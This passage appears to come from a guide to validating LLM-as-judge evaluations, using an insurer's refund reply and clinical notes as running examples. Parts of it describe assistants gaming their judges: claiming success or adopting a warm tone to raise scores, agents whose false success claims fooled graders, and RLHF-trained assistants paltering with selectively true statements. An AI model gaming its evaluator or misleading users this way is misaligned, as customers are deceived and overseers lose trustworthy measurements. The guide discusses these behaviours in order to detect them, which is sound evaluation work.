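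The usual remedy, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Single-output grading has a similar problem, because the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can affect which one the judge picks. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotates the list so that each score appears equally often in each position. For a pass-or-fail criterion, two runs are enough, one with "pass" first and one with "fail" first.

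Judges may also favour long answers, which look thorough. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this. The correlation between verdicts and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they warn that they used only one rubric and one measure. This is surprisingly low, because fuller answers are often better, so even a fair judge should show some correlation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested the bias more directly by adding irrelevant padding to answers. The bias score was 0.55 for the weakest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so length bias has shrunk but not disappeared.

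*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting all answers to the same length. Cutting is a bad idea when the judge is checking for completeness, because it could remove the sentence that gives the deadline. The insurer could instead add two polite paragraphs that contain no information to its faulty reply and check that the reply still fails the deadline criterion.

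Formatting and style can have a larger effect. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases, including preferences for attractive presentation and assertive wording, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the typical 2026 judge kept 65% of its verdicts on factual questions in a test of emotional tone, compared with 99% on a plain rerun. A judge with this weakness might rate the insurer's reply as complete because it is cheerful. Grading content and tone in separate prompts helps. The team can then test whether the content judge's verdict changes when the same facts are written in a flat or a warm tone.

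A judge may also prefer text from its own model family, possibly because the text is familiar to it. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, tested for this while choosing a judge for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The coach had two versions, one built on a Granite model and one on a Qwen model. If a Qwen judge scores the Qwen version higher, that version may be better, so they compared the judge's scores with those of a control judge. None of the judges met the researchers' criterion for bias. This is weak evidence that the bias is absent, because the study involved only two base models and no expert had graded the responses. The standard precaution is to use a judge from another family, although this may not help much if both models learned from similar text.

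Leniency does the most damage when a team is looking for soft failures, because a lenient judge misses many of them. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models checking feedback on high-school students' programs recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges that grade computer-operating agents, found that wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied much more on the agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss a failed run that ended with a claim of success. The insurer's reply could mislead a judge in a similar way, because "we'll have your dad's money back to you in no time" sounds as if the problem is solved. The team can require the judge to quote the words that satisfy each criterion before it passes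 the reply, or flag replies at a stricter threshold and accept more false alarms.

### High agreement can hide missed failures

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges came from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. According to DeShong and colleagues, it found that strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. Agreement was lower in specialist fields. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of answers. The experts agreed with the judges 68% of the time on dietetics and 64% on mental health. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so these figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.36 and 0.28 if the two choices were equally common.

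In spring 2026, the 21 judges tested by Norman and colleagues agreed with people on 79–85% of MT-Bench pairs, about the same as the best judges in 2023. Kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of it. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages leave out pairs that people called ties, but kappa apparently includes them, so the judges may do worst on those pairs.

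Newer models have improved more at judging correctness. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B, a 2024 model, to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. These tests ran with reasoning switched off, so the best judges may score higher with it on. But a judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Results on either benchmark may not carry over to detecting missing deadlines or unauthorised promises.

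Agreement is even less informative when failures are rare. The table shows an example in which 2% of 10,000 outputs fail. It compares the LLM judge from the first section, which has an 80% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, with a useless judge that passes every output.

| | LLM judge | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Failing outputs flagged | 160 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 980 of 9,800 | 0 of 9,800 |
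| Flag precision | 14% | None flagged |
| Agreement with experts | 89.8% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The LLM judge is right about 160 failures and 8,820 sound outputs, an overall agreement of 89.8%. The useless judge never finds a failure but is right about all 9,800 sound outputs, an overall agreement of 98%, so a team that picks its judge by this measure would choose the useless one.

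Kappa ranks the two correctly, but 0.21 makes the LLM judge look poor, because chance alone would produce about 87.1% agreement. On a test set where half the outputs fail, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a kappa of 0.70. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the base rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, because it depends only on the detection and false-alarm rates. But a judge can have good balanced accuracy and poor flag precision, as this one does.

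### Correcting the failure rate

The judge flags 1,140 of the 10,000 outputs, or 11.4%, which would be a bad estimate of a 2% failure rate. If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Flags come from two sources, failures that the judge detects and sound outputs that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = failure rate × detection rate + (1 − failure rate) × false-alarm rate

Multiplying out the last term and collecting the parts that contain the failure rate gives:

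flag rate = false-alarm rate + failure rate × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Solving for the failure rate gives the correction:

failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.014 / 0.70 = 0.02, the true 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula in this form and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to correct the results of medical screening tests. The estimator gives the share of outputs that fail but doesn't identify which ones.

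In practice, the team has to estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of expert labels, and small mistakes in those estimates can have large effects. The next table shows what happens when the true failure rate is 2% and the true false-alarm rate is 10%, but the labelled set gives a false-alarm rate one percentage point too low or too high.

| Judge's detection rate | Corrected rate if false alarms measure 9% | 10% | 11% |
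|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 2.0% | −3.2% |

The formula divides any error by the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. For the second judge this gap is only 20 points, so the estimate can fall below zero. If the two rates are equal, the judge flags failing and sound outputs equally often, so the flag rate carries no information about failures. Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which their release check flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true defect rate.

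Even the better judge gives a poor estimate here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the uncertainty of the corrected rate. With expert labels for 100 failing and 900 sound outputs, their formula gives a 95% margin of about 2.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to almost 5%. If the experts had labelled 1,000 outputs drawn at random and simply counted the failures, the margin would be about 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge can beat human labels alone under some conditions, but it loses here because failures are rare and false alarms common. In a case like this, the judge is better used to find individual failures than to estimate how common they are. (The section on human review covers ways to combine its scores with a human sample.)

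The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers. The judge had a detection rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 3% on the labelled set, and the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. Some of these were pairs of human comments, which the labelled set did not include. The researchers call the assumption "plausible but untested".

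*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores with one set of error rates for two models can make a wrong ranking worse. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge biology answers from Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. The gap between the judge's detection and false-alarm rates was 38 points on Qwen's answers but only 9 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave a range from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. That range is too wide to show which model is more accurate, but it doesn't give confident support to the wrong one.

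### Validating the judge

Before measuring anything, the team should fix the judge's model version, prompt, threshold, parsing code and temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies between runs. Changing any of these could alter the error rates.

Next, experts label a set of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 2% of outputs fail, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 failures. A judge that caught 16 of them could have a true detection rate from about 58% to 92%. So the team should add known failures from complaints, experts' reading and good replies that somebody has deliberately damaged. If the judge catches 80 out of 100 failures, the range narrows to about 71–87%. The team should not collect failures from outputs the judge flagged, because the judge would then appear to catch almost everything. Deliberately damaged replies may be easier to catch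 than natural failures, so the team should report results for them separately.

The sound outputs in the test set should come from ordinary traffic, since handpicked good replies may produce unusually few false alarms. If the set contains a larger share of failures than ordinary traffic, the team can't use it to measure flag precision directly. They can instead calculate precision from the judge's miss rate, its false-alarm rate, and the failure rate in ordinary traffic, estimated from a random sample.

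The team then needs to split the labelled outputs into two parts. It uses one to improve the judge's prompt and choose a threshold, and holds out the other for a single final measurement. All replies to the same customer message belong in the same part, or the judge's prompt may be tailored to cases that appear in the final test. If the team edits the prompt after seeing the held-out results, it needs fresh outputs for the next measurement.

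A team should break down its judge's results by kind of failure, because the judge may be good enough for one kind and not for another. Suppose a test set contains 80 failures of tone and 20 omissions. A judge that catches 76 of the tone failures and 4 of the omissions has a detection rate of 80%, even though it misses four omissions in five. Zhang and colleagues found that the automated checks on the ordering assistant did best on faults visible in one message, such as a made-up statistic, and worst on faults that depended on earlier messages. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then confirmed an order already in the cart, so the reply was safe only if the assistant had connected the two.

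Norman and colleagues also recommend running the judge at least three times on the same outputs, at temperature 0 and with caching off so that the system can't return a stored answer. Consistent scores can still be wrong, because a judge can make the same mistakes on every run. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in their study, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also had the strongest position bias.

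The team needs to repeat the validation whenever the judge or the assistant changes. If only the judge changes, the new one can grade the existing labelled outputs, which takes almost no work. If the assistant changes, experts have to label some of its new outputs, because the judge may be worse at spotting the new model's failures, as Fiedler's biology results show. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it. Regrading a small set of labelled outputs every week would help catch such updates.

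### Using a jury of judges

A majority vote among several judges can be more reliable than a single judge if they make their errors independently. Suppose three such judges each detect 80% of failures and raise false alarms on 10% of sound outputs. A majority vote would detect 89.6% of failures and raise false alarms on only 2.8% of sound outputs. If 2% of all outputs are failures, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures would rise from 14% with one judge to about 40% with the vote.

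But judges' errors are rarely independent. Judges are trained on similar text and given the same prompt, so they tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. If the prompt omits the policy terms, every judge in the jury will probably miss the bereavement exception. When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, averaging five judges reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and even a very large jury reduces it no more than two independent judges would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested juries of copies of one model and found that the dependence between their errors mattered more than jury size.

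Using different models reduces this problem, but the models may disagree about what the criterion means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models grade answers from GPT-4o-mini on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether the answer was safe, whether it was helpful and whether it carried enough warnings. One group of 300 prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. Another group of 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms.

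The judges agreed fairly well about safety on the English violence prompts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60). On the advice and decision prompts, they gave the same verdict 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Alpha tends to be low when one answer dominates, as "safe" did here, so the figure exaggerates the disagreement. But the disagreement was partly systematic. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges tended to accept them.

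A majority vote would overrule Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it might be right, and the study had no expert labels to check this against. Whether an assistant may give financial advice is a policy question that the organisation should answer in the rubric before any model applies it. The judges agreed much more closely on criteria tied to explicit wording, such as whether the model had refused a violent request, with an alpha of 0.90. So a jury works best when the criterion leaves little room for interpretation and the judges make different mistakes in applying it.

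The voting rule also affects how well a jury works. Because judges tend to be lenient, *Beyond Consensus* tested a minority veto, which rejects an output if a small number of judges object. The veto reduced the bias more than a majority vote did, but it still didn't work well because the individual judges missed too many bad outputs. A veto also causes more false alarms. If any one of the three independent judges above could flag an output, the jury would detect 99% of failures but also flag 27% of sound outputs, or about 2,660 of the 9,800. Before paying for a jury, a team should measure the jury's detection and false-alarm rates on the held-out set and compare them with those of its best single judge.

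### Optimising a system against its own judge

Once a judge is in place, developers will use its scores to improve the assistant. They may try fifty versions of the assistant's prompt and keep the one with the fewest flags, have the assistant write several replies and send the one with the highest score, or train the model with the score as its reward. In each case, a reply can score higher because it is better or because the judge overrates it, and the optimisation selects for both. Lee and colleagues warn that reported improvements may reflect errors in judgement rather than real gains. The risk grows with more optimisation, because a longer search has more chances to find replies that the judge overrates.

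The assistant would probably learn to exploit the biases above. If claims of success raise a judge's scores, as they did in *OSReward*, the assistant earns a better score by telling customers that their refund is on its way. If a warm tone raises the judge's grade for completeness, replies will get warmer without including more of the policy.

The correction formula can reveal the problem. Suppose the insurer revises its assistant until the judge flags only 8% of replies, down from 11.4%. If the judge's false-alarm rate were still 10%, it would flag about 10% of replies even if every one were sound. The corrected failure rate is (0.08 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about −3%, which is impossible. With 10,000 replies, chance is unlikely to explain this. Either the earlier measurement of false alarms was too high, or the revised assistant has changed how often the judge makes errors. The new replies may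 be clearer, so that the judge raises fewer false alarms, or they may contain failures that the judge no longer detects. The flag rate can't distinguish between these explanations, so experts have to label some of the new replies.

A second judge, kept out of the optimisation, is a cheaper check than expert grading. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's stay flat, the assistant is probably adapting to the first judge. But the two judges may share weaknesses, in which case both scores will rise. So experts should still grade a fresh batch of replies after each round of optimisation, and the developers shouldn't use those grades to choose between versions.

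## Checking for missing or misleadingly selected information

A judge can pass validation overall and still miss most omissions, so incompleteness needs its own check. That check must cover three cases. First, a needed fact may be absent, as when the insurer's reply omits the 30-day deadline. Second, a fact may appear without its qualification. "Your family can claim the premium back" is true only if they send in the death certificate in time, and a reader who doesn't know that may put off sending it for months. Third, every sentence may be true and relevant, but the selection may lead the reader to infer something false. If the daughter asks whether her family can have the money back and the assistant mentions only the 14-day rule, she will naturally assume that no other rule applies.

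### True statements that mislead

Psychologists call this last case paltering. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define it as actively using true statements to create a false impression. In one of their examples, a buyer asks about a company's sales next year, which the seller expects to be flat. The seller truthfully replies that sales have grown consistently for the past ten years. Saying "I expect sales to grow" would be a lie, and staying silent while the buyer assumed growth would be a lie by omission. By paltering, the seller actively misleads the buyer, as a liar would, but without saying anything false.

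The researchers asked 550 people online to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether the car has ever had problems. One group could either tell the truth or claim that it had never had any, and 55% chose the lie. The other group could either tell the truth or reply that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather. In this group 71% chose to mislead, although the palter gave them a smaller chance of winning a bonus than the lie gave the first group. They also rated their option as much more ethical. (Harvard investigated one co-author, Francesca Gino, over data in other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors state that she took no part in collecting it for this experiment, and the fourth doesn't know.)

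Someone who reviews an assistant's replies one sentence at a time can easily excuse a palter in the same way, because each sentence is true. But people who had been misled judged palters about as harshly as lies once they learned the truth.

A tester can judge whether a reply misleads by asking what the reader will come to believe, whether or not the model intends anything. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured paltering, which is misleading people with selected true statements, in shopping assistants that had access to a table of product features while the shopper could see only the price. They compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of training that rewards replies people rate highly. Another model, o3-mini, judged whether each reply paltered. After the training, more than 80% of replies earned the top satisfaction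 rating, but paltering rose by 57.8%, so a team that relied on satisfaction ratings would have picked the assistant that misled people more. A palter lowered the paper's measure of how well the shopper's choice turned out by 0.49 points before the training and by 0.89 after it, more than empty rhetoric, vague wording or unsupported claims did.

The models in this study are old, so current rates may be quite different. When a prompt told the assistant to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, paltering and the other three faults became more common across the models tested. This still seems relevant to customer service, since an insurer's assistant serves both by default. The labels are rough, because people who rated the same replies for these faults barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18). The o3-mini judge matched the majority on 70–90% of replies, and on all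 of those where at least 80% of people agreed, so it is probably reliable only for blatant cases.

A team can make paltering easier to check by writing down what the customer would infer from the reply. It gives a person or a model the customer's message and the reply, but not the policy terms, and asks what the customer would now believe about each decision she faces. For the insurer's reply, the answer would be something like "we get the money back only if he bought the policy in the last 14 days". The policy terms contradict that statement, but not the 14-day sentence itself. The team should validate this check like any other.

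### Clinical notes with one known fault

The most detailed test of whether judges notice missing facts comes from medicine, where software called an AI scribe turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of scribes' errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges that read both the transcript and the note. Fox works for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the paper recommends a method he and his colleagues designed. He was also the physician who validated its results. The team has released its test notes, prompts and most of the judges' verdicts, so others can check the work.

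The researchers needed notes that were certain to be missing one particular fact. They first considered using clinicians' notes from two public collections of simulated consultations as examples of complete notes. But all 98 notes they checked differed from their transcripts in ways that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. If these notes had been treated as complete, a judge that correctly flagged the differences would have been scored as wrong.

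The researchers built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls audited the list. The researchers then used the list to repair the clinician's note until no listed fact was missing. Two models from different families graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral, and the lower grade counted when they disagreed. Importance was hard to grade without guidance. Two models without a rubric agreed with a kappa of only 0.18, while the final pair, which had a written rubric, reached 0.66.

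The last step was to introduce one error into a repaired note, either by removing a fact or, for comparison, by adding or altering one. Removing a fact was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the clinical notes. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed a check by a panel of models. In most of the others, some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally.

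This produced 500 pairs of notes, one clean and one faulty. The fault was an omission in 298 pairs and a commission in 202. The researchers set aside five omission pairs because they had used those consultations to develop a prompt. Of the remaining 293 omissions, 150 left no trace of the fact in the note, 86 left a fragment of it, and 57 left it stated in full somewhere else.

The researchers tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off. The designs varied in whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether the researchers asked it once or eight times. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the faulty note below its clean counterpart, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would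 score 0.5.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
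| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Paired discrimination overstates how well a judge would do in real use, where it has no clean version of the note to compare with. When judges saw one note at a time (last two columns), two designs flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions but also about 32% of the clean ones. The others flagged both kinds of note at nearly the same rate.

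All the errors of commission came from an earlier version of the benchmark, so they might differ from the omissions in ways the researchers didn't intend. But the gap widened slightly when the researchers counted only the newly built omissions. The best of the eight designs also had an AUC of 0.81 on a separate set of errors that outside physicians had labelled, compared with 0.58 on the omissions. Physicians miss omissions too, but in one study of drafted patient messages, they missed other errors about as often.

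### Why rewording and voting did not help

As the table shows, three changes each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.04 or 0.05 on average: telling the judge to check for completeness, asking for a score, and asking eight times. None of them enabled the judge to tell a single incomplete note from a complete one at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less. They mainly changed how readily the judge flagged anything.

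In a test using physician-labelled errors, adding a completeness clause to a judge's prompt raised its detection rate from 88% to 97%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 53% to 73%. AUC stayed at about 0.8, so the clause had moved the operating point along the same curve, much as lowering the threshold would have done.

Voting fails here as it does with a jury of similar judges, because all eight answers share the same blind spot.

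One change of wording did help a little. Composo's own production judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line made no improvement, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the detection rate from 13.1% (with the line deleted) to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. The judge still scored only 0.56 on pairs.

The researchers also tried an automatic prompt optimiser called GEPA, which runs a prompt on examples and uses a description of the resulting mistakes to rewrite it. One rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the data used to select it, but scored 2.3 points below the original on new consultations. Another gained 0.4 points on new consultations, far less than the variation between runs. The search tested every prompt with reasoning switched off, so it shows little about what an optimiser could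 find with a larger budget. For example, one winning prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check them one by one, which it had no room to do.

Fox and colleagues think all these remedies fail because an omission leaves no text for the judge to point to. They take this explanation from *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). *AbsenceBench* gave 14 models poems, number sequences and code changes, each with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked which were missing. A simple program could solve the task perfectly.

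Three of the models also took a reverse test, in which they had to find lines that didn't belong. On poems, all three had F1 scores of about 99.5% for inserted lines, but only 30% to 74% for missing ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model compares its current position with every earlier piece of text and uses those that match. A deleted line has no position in the text, so there is nothing to match.

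To test this idea, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap, and scores on the poems rose to between 50% and 87%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also makes the task easier. The model no longer has to find the gap before copying out the missing line.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be much better at spotting deleted lines. But a judge's task is harder than the one in *AbsenceBench*, because the judge has no complete version of the output to compare with the faulty one, and the missing information could have been worded in many ways. Marking the gaps for the judge would require already knowing where they are.

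### List the facts, then check each one

The judge does better when its task is to look for particular facts. The procedure that Fox and colleagues recommend has four steps:

1. **List.** A model reads the source and lists the facts that a good output would contain. It does not see the output, which might otherwise shape the list.
2. **Grade.** A second call removes duplicates and anything the source doesn't support, then grades each remaining fact for importance using a written rubric.
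3. **Check.** For each fact, a model decides whether the output contains it in full, in part or not at all. In the full version, another call looks again at any fact marked absent.
4. **Decide.** Ordinary code flags the output if any critical fact is absent.

The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On a held-out set of 151 pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. It reached 0.63 when it had the list in its prompt but still gave one overall score. A simpler version of the procedure, which skipped the grading step but gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. More reasoning also helped the ordinary judge, but with both reasoning and the list it reached only 0.70.

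How the code combines the verdicts matters just as much. A typical list had about 38 facts, so one missing fact lowered the share present by less than three percentage points. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, a difference too small for a threshold to separate them well. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the share present caught 7.6% of the faulty notes. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate.

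The optimiser's prompt from the previous experiment can do the same thing more cheaply, in a single call. With a large reasoning budget, the judge could finally follow the instruction to list the facts and check them. It nearly always gave clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs.

The table gives the results on the full benchmark. The last three columns show what these results would mean in practice, assuming 1,000 notes, 50 of which have an omission.

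| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty notes flagged | Sound notes flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 4 of 50 | 62 of 950 | About 1 in 16 |
| Four steps, critical-fact rule | 24.6% | 2.7% | 12 of 50 | 26 of 950 | About 1 in 3 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 18 of 50 | 59 of 950 | About 1 in 4 |

Both methods are much better than an ordinary judge, but both miss most omissions. They do better on critical omissions, of which the four steps catch 39.7% and the single prompt catches 58.9%. The four steps cost about $0.45 per note and the single prompt about $0.05 per call. The four steps produce a more useful flag because they name the missing fact and quote the transcript, so a reviewer can check for a missing penicillin allergy, for example, in seconds. The single prompt returns only a number,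 so the reviewer has to reread the whole note to find what is missing.

The importance grade "critical" was probably a little too generous. Fox re-graded ten facts that had triggered the rule and at first agreed with that grade for only one. After reviewing them again with more context, he agreed on six, and he considered all ten clinically relevant. Changing the rubric would change both error rates.

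The four-step procedure is also bad at finding commissions, since an invented symptom doesn't make any listed fact disappear. It scored only 0.66 on pairs with commissions, well below all eight ordinary designs, so a team using it should also run an ordinary judge. The single prompt scored 0.98 on the same pairs.

### Other models, repeated facts and real notes

A judge from the Gemini family showed the same asymmetry in two of the eight designs, with scores of about 0.96 on commissions and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions. The better of these two designs was still useful on single notes. In one call and without a list of facts, it detected about 20% of omissions with 1–4% false alarms. The Gemini model always generates reasoning before its answer, so the improvement could come from the reasoning or from the model itself. Either way, a team should test a plain completeness question on a strong current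 model before adopting the full four-step procedure. With Gemini, at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the four steps detected 22.1% of omissions and the plain judge detected 16.5%.

Both methods miss almost every omission where the fact is gone from its proper place but still appears elsewhere in the note. The four-step method caught none of the 57 such omissions, and the single prompt caught four. A reader can miss the remaining mention, which was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases in the whole collection. A doctor who looks only at the examination findings, for example, won't see a finding that appears only in the treatment plan. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this. The problem should be smaller in a three-sentence reply, but it could easily affect a long report or a contract summary.

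The thresholds didn't carry over to real notes either. The researchers tested 261 notes written by three commercial scribes. A panel had verified an omission in 87 of them and passed the other 174. The four steps flagged 52% of the notes with omissions and 22% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with omissions and 44% of the others. Real notes leave out more than the constructed ones, which were complete except for one deliberate fault, so some of the false alarms may point to real gaps that the panel didn't count.

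After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt detected 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. The best of the eight ordinary designs detected 29.9% with 9.8% false alarms, without any adjustment. The single prompt's advantage was much smaller than on the benchmark. Nobody reset the four-step rule, so no tested setting keeps its false alarms below 10% on real notes. It flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and 34 of those flags named the fact the panel had found missing, according to an automatic comparison of the wording. A team that adopts either method should set the threshold on its own outputs and measure the error rates again.

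### Checking the refund reply

For the insurer, the source is the policy terms and the customer's message. A model that reads both but not the reply might produce the list below. The grades follow the insurer's rubric.

| Fact | Grade | In the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| After the policyholder's death, the family can reclaim the premium no matter when he bought the policy | Critical | Absent |
| The family must claim within 30 days of the death | Critical | Absent |
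| The family must send the death certificate | Major | Absent |
| He died last week, so they have about three weeks left | Major | Absent |
| The company refunds any travel policy cancelled within 14 days of purchase | Minor | Present |

Two critical facts are missing, so the code flags the reply and names them. The deadline has its own row because a checker could easily mark "the family can claim within 30 days" as present when a reply mentions only the right to claim. Listing qualifications separately is the simplest way to catch missing ones. The list also deals indirectly with the palter. The reply states the 14-day rule correctly, and adding the exception removes the daughter's reason to think it is the only rule.

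The model that writes the list should read the full policy terms. If it reads only the passages that the assistant's search retrieved, and the search missed the bereavement exception, the list will omit the exception, as the reply did.

Choosing what belongs on the list is harder for the insurer than for a clinic, because most of what a patient says in a consultation belongs in the note, but most of an insurance policy has nothing to do with this customer. In the benchmark, after the audit had removed a few bad lists, the listing model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations. Chen and colleagues found that models are poor at listing, but their models often had to infer what belonged on the list, whereas the facts in a transcript are already on the page. The insurer's case is somewhere in between, since the exception is in the terms but someone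 has to notice that a death makes it relevant.

This checklist, like any written for each prompt, suits an eval suite better than live traffic. Once a claims handler has corrected the list for a test message, the insurer can reuse it for every release. Reusing it also removes most of the cost, because listing and grading accounted for 90% of the $0.45 per note.

### Answers without a source document

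When a patient asks a chatbot a medical question, there may be no transcript or policy to take the facts from. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges could still identify incomplete answers. They define an answer as incomplete if its omissions could lead the patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary care.

The evaluation used two sets of answers. In MedExpert, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 answers about mental health and pregnancy, and 34% of the answers were incomplete. The other set was 1,281 questions and answers from HealthBench, and 77% of those answers were incomplete. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and a medical model, OpenBioLLM, served as judges. The table shows the range of AUC across the three judges for each type of rubric.

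| Rubric | MedExpert | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point scale for missing content | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Five-point scale based on potential harm | 0.50–0.56 | 0.53–0.66 |
| Checklist for each question | 0.50–0.51 | 0.85–0.93 (not a fair test) |

The high figures for checklists on HealthBench mostly measure agreement between models, so they don't show that the judges agreed with clinicians. Clinicians wrote the criteria, but GPT-4.1 decided which answers met them, and the judges then applied the same criteria to the same answers. The figures suggest that different models can apply an expert's checklist in much the same way. On MedExpert the judges had to write the checklists themselves, and their results were no better than chance.

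Excluding that unfair test, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across prompts with and without worked examples. The examples made some judges flag many more answers. With the three-point scale, adding them raised Llama's F1 on HealthBench from 0.07 to 0.61. DeLucia and colleagues describe this as a change of threshold with no gain in discrimination. That is slightly too strong, since Llama's AUC also rose from 0.53 to 0.63. But the same addition lowered GPT-5 Mini's AUC from 0.64 to 0.58, so worked examples don't reliably improve discrimination.

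These judges would save clinicians almost no work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have to review 90–92% of all answers, about as many as if they chose answers at random.

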